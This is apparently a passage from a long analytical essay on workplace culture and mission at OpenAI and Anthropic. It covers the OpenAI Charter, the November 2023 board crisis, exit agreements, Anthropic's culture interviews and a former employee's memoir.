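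Outsiders may also find it harder to judge the technical claims in the future. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models to themselves, an employee who doubts her colleagues' beliefs about them will find few people outside the company who know enough to discuss her doubts.

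## OpenAI from its Charter to 2026

At OpenAI, an employee with few people to discuss her doubts with could still cite the Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018 that described a situation in which the company would stop competing. Few companies have given their staff a similar document. The Charter became part of how OpenAI paid people and how its leaders talked. In November 2023 the board said it had dismissed the chief executive to defend the mission, and the staff accused the board of undermining that mission.

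### What the Charter promised

OpenAI's founders assumed that somebody would build powerful AI whatever they did. In a 2015 message quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. He suggested a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked, so financial reward was part of the plan from the start.

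In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised that its main duty would be to humanity, and that it would try to limit conflicts of interest among its employees and investors. It also said that it had to be at the cutting edge, because advocating safety would not be enough. But it would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe AGI, and it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

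Suppose an OpenAI engineer thinks in 2025 that a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI by 2027. To invoke the clause, she has to persuade her managers that the estimate is right, that the rival is ahead, and that it is careful enough to deserve help. Managers who want to keep competing can accept the clause and dispute any of these points. Still, the clause lets her ask whether the company should stop competing, and she can do so without seeming to reject its purpose.

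Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, put the clause at the top of his demands when OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal gave Microsoft the power to block mergers. He later said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". In Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. According to Tech Brew, the investigation draws on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made at OpenAI. The notes are a valuable record, but they reflect the view of a man who now runs a competitor.

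OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as one of the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) included nothing like it in *Our principles*. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with other AGI efforts before going further, which is a much looser commitment. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. But Altman did not withdraw the Charter, and it was still on the company's website in June. In the same post, he promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he didn't mention the clause. An engineer who wanted to invoke it that summer had no ruling on whether the Charter or Altman's post applied.

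Journalists paid more attention to another change, the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement, which Gioino (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the wording through the company's tax filings and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The removal is weaker evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed than it seems, because the 2018 Charter had already stated the mission in nearly the same sentence. The loss of the clause matters more because the clause committed OpenAI to act.

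### Karen Hao's reporting

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. Many asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation or had no permission to speak. Her article for *MIT Technology Review*, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), reported that the company advertised openness but was secretive and competitive inside.

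OpenAI had made the Charter part of its pay scale. Beside columns for engineering and research, the scale listed the attitudes the company expected at each level. Fairly junior staff had to understand and internalise the Charter, and the most senior had to hold others accountable for upholding it. Hao wrote that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, recited the Charter "like scripture", and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) called its standing quasi-religious.

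Etzioni expected pay and moral commitment to work on different people, but here OpenAI was paying for commitment. A manager can't observe whether someone has internalised a document and will probably go by what that person says in meetings, which rewards people for sounding keen. The scale could also protect a critic, because a senior engineer who told colleagues that a project broke the Charter was doing what her job description required.

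OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Hao reported that most saw the vote as a fun way to bond, that estimates varied widely, and that half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years. Few companies survey disagreement about their central belief, and the range of answers suggests that nobody had imposed a single view. AI has advanced so fast since then that the half who expected AGI by about 2035 do not look gullible.

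Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the stranger rituals, which Hao and Charlie Warzel described in *The Atlantic* in November 2023. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. At the 2022 holiday party, Sutskever led a chant of "Feel the AGI!" Employees liked the phrase enough to make it a reaction emoji in the company's chat system. At a leadership gathering, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI whose aims conflicted with humanity's. Hao later reported that Sutskever had also told researchers they would build a bunker before releasing AGI.

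These stories made OpenAI sound like a cult, but they are also the kind that people remember and tell reporters. People can use an emoji sincerely or as a joke, as employees at Tech did with slogans. The effigy is harder to interpret as a way of silencing doubt, because it dramatised the fear that the company's own product might turn out to be dangerous. Sutskever, who led the chant, became the most consequential dissenter in OpenAI's history a year later.

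Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with about 260 people, including, by her count, more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees. She told Big Think that the company put "blinkers on its employees" by convincing them that the ends justified the means. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, she also said that every employee would define AGI differently, which left the mission open to ideological interpretation. OpenAI had published a definition, though staff may not have used it. Her two claims are compatible if the leaders' interpretation prevailed whenever it mattered, but the disagreement among employees about the goal suggests that the company was not very effective at narrowing their views.

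In an email to staff that Hao later published, Altman called the 2020 article "clearly bad" but agreed that its criticism of the gap between OpenAI's image and reality was fair. He was harsher about her book. Before it came out, he posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two books about the company, neither of them hers, and complained of people "intent on twisting things". Hao said OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate but never did. Without official access, she had to rely on people willing to talk without permission, who are likely to be unhappier than their colleagues.

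### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Much of what is known about its reasons comes from testimony in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against the company. Helen Toner, then a director, attributed the dismissal to a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than to a single cause (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever, also a director, confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

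The board told employees almost none of this at the time, and others gave them their own accounts. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

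On Monday 20 November the staff published a letter demanding that the board resign and bring both men back, and threatening to leave for Microsoft. The day before, the board had called its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission", according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow* quotes the staff as writing that the board had "undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the board had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of the Charter, in which OpenAI had said it would be satisfied if others succeeded with its help, but it sounded like contempt to people who had spent years building the company.

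Tech.co reported about 500 signatures early that day. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed by the evening, and the total later passed 750, or 97%. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was first on the list, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days before, was twelfth. Altman was back by Wednesday, and most of the old board was gone.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and attributed it to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, according to Fortune (2024). It found that the directors had acted within their powers and not out of concern about product safety, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The common account that a cautious board tried to stop an unsafe product is therefore too simple.

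### Why nearly everyone signed

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Altman | Staff rallied to him within hours, before they knew why he had gone | Sutskever and Murati had both complained about his honesty |
| The mission | The letter appealed to it, and safety researchers signed | Signers threatened to move to a company with no such mission |
| Money | A share sale was pending | Microsoft had offered to match their pay |
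| Peer pressure | Some employees said they had felt pressed to sign | Hundreds signed before there was a large majority to follow |
| Fear of collapse | Three signers gave it as their reason under oath | Why staff wanted the company to survive |

Staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) notes that this would have let staff cash in some of their equity. Salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years, or about $500,000 a year, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match the equity, and some staff doubted the promise.

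Wccftech, relaying the same *Business Insider* report, describes the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff that most signers did not want to carry out. On this account, they signed the letter because they thought the threat was the most likely way to avoid having to move there.

The report also described pressure to sign. One participant in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an online discussion, compared signing to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by defecting whatever the others do. But he also argued that signing became more attractive as more people signed, because shares in an empty company would be worthless, which is closer to Granovetter's threshold model. The signatures were public and everyone could see the count, as Granovetter's model requires. Someone who hesitated at the fiftieth name could watch the list reach 500, and by then her colleagues could work out whose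 names were missing. An employee who saw Murati and Sutskever near the top might also have concluded that even Altman's critics now thought the board was wrong about him.

Three people who signed the letter later testified about their reasons, and none claimed to have done so out of devotion to Altman. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," Sutskever testified, according to CTech. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati told the court Altman had misled her about a safety review, but that she had backed his return because OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she had signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about AI safety.

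These three aren't typical of the 750 who signed. Two were executives who had raised complaints about Altman, and Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion by 2026, so saving the company protected his own fortune. But the three show that people could sign despite serious doubts about Altman, and fear of collapse is the only explanation in the table that accounts for signers who distrusted him. Peer pressure probably accounts for more of the last 200 names than of the first 500.

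The summary of Hao's account in *Empire of AI* also suggests that staff may have come to see the mission as inseparable from Altman's leadership. If so, loyalty to him and commitment to the mission were a single motive. It would also mean that OpenAI had made little progress with what Weber called routinisation. The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but within five days it was clear that hardly any staff would work under that authority. The case differs from Weber's usual examples of charismatic leadership, however, because Microsoft had offered to hire all the staff. Without that offer, they would have had much less to threaten the board with.

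The near-unanimity alone is weak evidence of what staff believed, because every motive in the table was a reason to sign. Researchers could learn more by comparing employees who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none, but nobody has published such a comparison. They could also study the 20 or so people who never signed.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Companies commonly ask departing employees not to disparage them in return for severance pay, but threatening to take back vested equity was very unusual.

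Fortune (2024) quotes Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left a year earlier, as saying he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on safety and governance, refused to sign, giving up equity that he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. *Vox* then published company papers with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity, though he may not have read them closely. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, and released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. It also removed the terms from its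 standard exit papers. In June it said that former staff would have the same access as current staff to share sales, one of their few ways to turn the equity into cash.

In Etzioni's terms, this was utilitarian control. It worked through a loss of money, regardless of what a departing employee believed. Hilton complied without changing his mind. Under normative control, a former researcher might keep quiet because criticism would hurt friends or help a less careful rival. Some probably did, but the agreements make it impossible to say how many.

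The agreements also spoil some of the best evidence about the company. Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but until May 2024 most of OpenAI's former employees still had shares at stake, so their silence is almost no evidence that they were content. The agreements explain less of the silence among current employees, because the secrecy terms kept many of them from hearing about the threat. Its revelation caused an uproar inside the company. Lunenburg's claim that two kinds of power neutralise each other seems to hold better here than it did for generous pay, perhaps because staff who had thought of their equity as a share in a common purpose now saw it used to silence people.

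### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, among them Hilton and Kokotajlo, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary protections for whistleblowers cover illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

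- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism financially
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- to let staff criticise the company in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Seven months earlier, more than 700 of their colleagues had put their names to the letter supporting Altman. The two letters asked for different things, so the numbers don't measure how many employees agreed with each, but the anonymity shows that these four thought publicly signing this letter was much riskier than signing the earlier one. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for concerns.

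By then people were leaving as well as writing letters. In May, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, after Sutskever and his co-leader Jan Leike resigned. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". As at the Stanford project's start-ups, the people who minded a change of direction most were leaving, which left fewer people with low thresholds for speaking up.

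### A company of newcomers

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer and former start-up founder, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later. In that time the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. Even if all 770 people employed in November 2023 had stayed, they would have made up only about a quarter of the company when he left. His essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on his own website in July 2025, is the fullest friendly account by a former employee.

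French-Owen found little formal direction. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, someone told him there wasn't one, and small groups started projects without asking permission. Several teams had built prototypes of a coding agent before the company decided to launch one, called Codex. He came back early from paternity leave to help, and the team of about 17 finished it in seven weeks. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, then got up at 5.30 with a newborn and was back in the office at seven. "Every week counted", he wrote, because rivals were moving too. He doesn't mention anyone ordering him to do this, and he calls the launch one of the highlights of his career.

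Kunda would have recognised the hours and the absence of a supervisor. But French-Owen writes at least as much about the product, the speed and the talent of his colleagues as about humanity, and he compares the sprint to his time at a start-up incubator. An engineer who has founded a company may work this way anywhere, so his hours are poor evidence of how OpenAI's mission affected him.

French-Owen also describes a secretive company, where he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on and revenue figures were closely guarded. Executives often joined discussions on the internal chat, but employees, unlike TechCo's staff, could not see most of what the executives knew. He thought outsiders underestimated the safety work. Most of the work he saw concerned practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and less of it concerned AI that seeks power or rapidly improves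 itself. Campbell, who joined in 2021, testified that talk of AGI and safety was common when she arrived and that the company later became more focused on products. Field and colleagues' lab participants still reported regular talk of automated AI research. They worked on research while French-Owen worked on a product, which may be enough to explain the difference.

"Everyone I met there is actually trying to do the right thing," he wrote. He had some reason to be kind, since he had no quarrel with OpenAI and thought he might go back, but by then the company no longer threatened its critics' equity. He noticed that long-serving employees were more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a nonprofit for good, while others had joined a company with a hugely popular app. An appeal to the Charter would mean less to the second group because they had not been there when pay depended on it.

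Former staff still used the mission against the company. Fortune reported that twelve of them asked a federal judge in April 2025 to let them weigh in on Musk's lawsuit, and accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and its mission. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI when the case came to trial a year later. The company's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, a defence that did not depend on whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

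In September 2024 OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team, led by the researcher Joshua Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. The team's job resembled that of ConsultancyCo's culture manager. In February 2026 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Its six or seven members moved to other parts of the company, and Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation.

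OpenAI had broken up Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, in late 2024, and about half of its members left. She told the court that she saw no opening elsewhere in the company for the work she wanted to do, and that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. The Mission Alignment team was smaller and its job was closer to communication than to research, so its end is weaker evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety, but it left no team with the mission as its whole job. Achiam testified for the company in May and confirmed that his equity was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Musk's lawyers raised the figure to suggest a motive, but someone who joined a small nonprofit lab because he believed in it could have ended up just as rich.

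In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information. The following month Altman and Brockman restated the company's purpose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An engineer who wants such a limit can now quote the company's founders, but one who thinks OpenAI should stop building smarter AI would be contradicting them, because they call it "imperative" to continue.

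## Anthropic from forty employees to five thousand

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does much of the work that OpenAI had given to a dedicated mission team before disbanding it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he probably spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the company's culture was good. He said this was because the company had grown to 2,500 employees, and he could no longer get involved in every model and product or explain the company's purpose to people one at a time.

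Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls that the company had about forty people on two floors of a San Francisco office when he joined in late 2022. By the time its shares began trading in November 2026, it had more than 5,000. Even if all forty had stayed, they would have made up less than 1% of the staff. At least half of the staff had joined in the previous nine months and had to learn what the founders intended from interviews, essays and talks.

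### The culture interview

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee chosen for the task. Candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. A former employee said that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them.

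Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, has said that Anthropic has had this kind of interview "since day one", and its careers page from May 2022 supports this. The question about worthless stock may be newer. Two former employees told Mills that the question had not always been part of the process, and anonymous posts by candidates suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025.

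In November 2026 *The Washington Post* published an account of Anthropic's culture, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with it, including current and former employees. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes it at length. The reporters saw a screenshot of a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that this was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report, adds that the company sent candidates two of Amodei's long essays before the interview, and that interviewers asked how well they had understood his ideas.

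Sending candidates the essays is fairer than revealing the beliefs after they have joined, because those who disagree can withdraw. But it also shows the others what to say. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, so Anthropic probably hires some people who are only acting along with the sincere, as Sunray did. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Most people would feel the same, and an interviewer who marks them down for saying so rewards either unusual devotion or a willingness to exaggerate.

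Critics overlook the question's candor. An interviewer who asks it is telling a candidate that Anthropic might one day stop, which few companies would mention to someone they hoped to hire. But in the scenario, the company's leaders have already decided to stop, and the candidate only has to accept the loss. She doesn't have to say what she would do if she thought Anthropic should stop and its leaders disagreed.

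Few employees seem to leave Anthropic. *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts voluntary turnover at only 1%. Turnover at the start-ups in the Stanford study averaged 13% a year, though the two figures may not count the same departures. The low figure suggests that the departure of doubters explains little of the agreement inside Anthropic, and that hiring explains more. It doesn't prove that staff were content, because they had a strong financial reason to stay until the listing.

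### Giving the equity away

While Vendrov was considering his job offer, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. He doesn't report what happened to anyone who said no.

A pledge like this could make it easier to speak up, because an employee who has promised away two-thirds of her shares has less to lose personally if her objection delays a product. But the value of her gift depends on the share price, so if she cares more about charity than her own comfort, she still has a reason to want the company to do well. She may even feel worse about objecting, because most of the loss would fall on the causes she supports.

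Newcomers also learn from the pledge what sort of person works there, and when a recruiter mentions the co-founders, refusal looks like a difference of character. Dario Amodei has since repeatedly promised to donate 80% of his wealth. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), the company's prospectus describes the 80% pledge as revocable.

### "Vision quests" and long memos

Every two weeks Amodei speaks to the whole company for about an hour. He told Patel that he brings a three- or four-page document, covers three or four topics, such as new models, rival companies or geopolitics, and then takes questions. A large fraction of the staff attend in person or online. He also writes at length in his own channel on the company's Slack, often in reply to worries staff raise in surveys.

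Employees call the talks "Dario Vision Quests". Amodei says he resisted the name because it made him sound as if he went off to smoke peyote, but it stuck. Kunda would have called the joke role distancing. It is a mild example, because Amodei tells the joke himself and the employees who make it still attend the talks.

Amodei said he wanted a reputation for telling staff the truth and avoiding "corpo speak", the defensive language that companies use in public. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares this with the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, whose critics have said such bluntness can make employees more guarded. At Tech, specialists polished the leaders' speeches, and anyone could tell they were performances. An hour of apparently unguarded talk is harder to dismiss. It gives staff better information and also gives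 Amodei a better chance to persuade them, whether or not he is right.

In a 2022 internal memo included in court records, he put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%. According to the *Post*, his output has made several beliefs seem obvious inside the company, including that AI will inevitably surpass people, that the United States must limit China's AI development and that Claude might be conscious.

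However, many staff probably believed the first of these before they heard him speak. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the community of people worried about AI safety. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, its author reported that several employees had confirmed that Amodei was less convinced about superintelligence than they were. The author was paraphrasing private conversations, and doing so to defend a post they admitted was not very well written. If the report is accurate, these employees did not simply absorb their chief executive's views, because their own were stronger.

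In August 2026, the technology news site The Information published a profile titled *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. It described a "bunkerlike mentality" that confuses outsiders but produces intense loyalty among employees. In a full Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a former employee recalls that staff thought AI's rapid progress would not last for ever and saw their work as a once-in-a-civilisation chance. The profile connects this urgency narrative to long hours. Several other former employees said that Amodei's sense of historic purpose had made people more loyal.

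Opposition to OpenAI, and above all to Sam Altman, also held the founders together, someone who spoke to them often in the early days told The Information. Some staff joke that Amodei has a derangement syndrome about Altman. Employees can show that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI far more easily than they can show that it is careful enough, so the rivalry gives them a convenient standard.

| Subject | On the record | From anonymous sources |
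|---|---|---|
| Culture interview | Daniela Amodei confirmed it; the 2022 careers page mentions it | Interviewers may ask about stock going to zero |
| Equity pledge | Vendrov says a recruiter asked him for two-thirds | Nothing further |
| Talks and memos | Amodei described the talks to Patel; court records include the 2022 memo | Staff treat some of his beliefs as obvious |
| Loyalty | Amodei says staff trust one another's motives | Former employees say his sense of purpose strengthened it |

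The company's methods are therefore well documented, but their effect on people's beliefs is not. Most of the anonymous sources spoke to reporters writing about an unusual company, and reporters tend to keep the most striking remarks.

### A junior employee's doubts

Vendrov is one of the few former employees to have described daily life at Anthropic under his own name. His memoir covers October 2022 to May 2023, and he published it three years later. He warns that the memoir is the experience of "one guy in a junior role", not a description of the company. He wrote down very little at the time, gives only the gist of conversations, and changed personal details.

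He also chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembered them best and partly because describing them would not break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The memoir is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic felt to him than of how its leaders made decisions. It may also be unrepresentative of junior employees, since a perfectly happy one would have had less to write about.

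Vendrov had been leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI, but a conversation with an Anthropic co-founder changed his mind. Vendrov had remarked that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder disagreed, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and they trusted him. Looking back, Vendrov thinks this was when he decided to join. The co-founder had given him a reason to think that Anthropic could influence events, but had also offered him a place near people who mattered, and Vendrov doesn't separate the two in his account.

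One day at lunch somebody said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or ruin its future. Vendrov's teammate replied that some people were there because they thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

Nobody rebuked the teammate for contradicting the official purpose in front of colleagues, and the only consequence was apparently a silence. But Vendrov remembered that silence for years. A newcomer at the same table might have learned that it was acceptable to work at the company for the technology but slightly embarrassing to say so. Rules like this are hard to find by asking employees what the company forbids.

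Another evening the company brought in a sushi chef as a surprise. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that the meal had made him uncomfortable, adding "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar" and that he would have preferred rice and beans. The office continued to stock croissants that Vendrov considered the best in the country. The co-founder was being open by criticising the company in front of everyone, but he was also telling forty or so people how they ought to feel about a dinner that most of them had presumably enjoyed.

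Vendrov's own doubts were about the work. By November he had noticed that he was not very motivated. Managers had told him he could help decide how the company used its models for good, but they had already made most of those decisions. Anthropic was pursuing what he called boring uses, such as automated customer support, to earn revenue and train bigger models. He also couldn't see how training helpful, honest and harmless assistants would still be enough as AI grew more powerful. He weighed these doubts against his brilliant colleagues, leaders who were "very responsive to criticism", and his own weakness for grand theories, and writes, "I swallow my doubts".

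In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy. He had a gut feeling that Anthropic was not doing what mattered, but he found the arguments "very persuasive" and couldn't "win any" of them. He concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence.

Vendrov's colleagues may have been right. A researcher who keeps losing arguments to well-informed people should usually become less confident, and Vendrov had learned from earlier work not to trust his theories too much. But he was arguing from a feeling against a worked-out case, which put him at a disadvantage whoever was right. HiCo had an unwritten rule against speaking without solid data. A company that prizes good arguments may enforce that rule more strictly than one that prizes obedience, and its employees will experience this as intellectual honesty. The remedy would have been to give Vendrov a few weeks to turn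 the feeling into something his colleagues could test.

When Vendrov told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working more hours so that he could do those as well. Vendrov wrote in his journal that this must be what a high-performance environment looked like. Managers at Ditto had likewise told an engineer that he could help colleagues in his own time.

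Later he also worried that companies were training their AI assistants to behave like traumatised bureaucrats, because governments and corporate customers found that character useful. Unable to sleep at two in the morning, he messaged a stranger on Twitter who had raised the question, and they talked by phone. He doesn't mention taking this worry to his managers. After a follow-up call with the stranger's friend, he considered reporting the call to the company's security staff, but decided he had revealed nothing confidential.

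### His theory of the "good guys"

In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) makes the broader claim that Anthropic is built to accumulate power as long as its people can still see themselves as the good guys, or at least as no worse than Altman. He doesn't accuse them of faking. He writes that they want to look good to themselves, to thinkers they admire and to future historians, and that the company has made serious sacrifices for this. He also says that many individuals there are wholeheartedly pursuing the good. But he argues that a large organisation can't coordinate around what is actually good, only around what its members recognise as good.

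The problem with this theory is that almost any good deed fits it. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. An admirer will see both decisions as principled, and Vendrov can say they kept the story consistent. Mills points out that the decisions may not even have cost Anthropic revenue, because the Claude app reached the top of the American download charts after the dispute with the military.

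A better test would be a decision that cost money and that outsiders were unlikely to notice. 赵's *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, a Chinese account based largely on The Information's reporting, describes one. After researchers found that Claude 4 was worryingly good at helping with biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic built filters to block such requests. The filters were expensive to run and often stopped harmless conversations. When the finance team complained that they were reducing profit margins, Amodei insisted on keeping them for safety. The case doesn't refute Vendrov, because a release of dangerous information would have ruined the company's reputation. But it is stronger evidence against him than a refusal that made headlines.

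### How far staff disagree in the open

Vendrov's statement that leaders responded well to criticism is more credible because he also described losing his motivation in the same passage. Amodei takes questions after his talks and answers survey complaints in writing. According to *Mission as Management*, a blog post that draws on a *Time* profile, all technical staff, from new recruits to founding executives, have the same job title, "Member of Technical Staff". The post says that authority at Anthropic comes from the quality of an argument and not from rank. Vendrov's experience suggests that this is partly true, but that it didn't help someone who had no argument ready.

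At Anthropic, as at TechCo, candour did not necessarily give employees influence. Anthropic accepted investment from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although Amodei had written that AI should help democracies to undermine authoritarian governments. He told staff on Slack that it was unfortunately difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Few chief executives would be so candid in writing, but employees' objections did not stop the investment.

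The best evidence that Anthropic hires people with deep reservations is its hiring of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He wrote that AI of the kind Anthropic builds had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play a part in that. He also thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he thought work on Claude's character could help.

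Carlsmith had studied the dangers of AI for years before he joined, so Anthropic cannot have talked him into his views. He came close to saying that the company had no right to do what it does, which is one of the objections that the mission argument makes hardest to raise. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself. However, he was already a well-known writer whose arrival reflected well on the company. An unknown engineer might get a cooler reception for publishing the same reservations, and might not be hired after raising them in the culture interview.

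Amodei told Patel that everyone at Anthropic was on the same page about the mission and that "everyone is debating and discussing how best to accomplish the mission". Willmott would have said that this leaves out the more important question of whether to pursue it. Amodei also valued that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Such faith makes it easier to criticise a colleague's plan, because he won't take it as an attack, but harder to suggest that he wants the plan because it will make him rich.

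### Mission and money after the listing

A source told Mills that by the summer of 2026 Amodei himself had begun to question whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Fore (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company's leaders were worried about the wealth staff expected from the coming listing. Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, but candidates could see that its shares might be worth millions.

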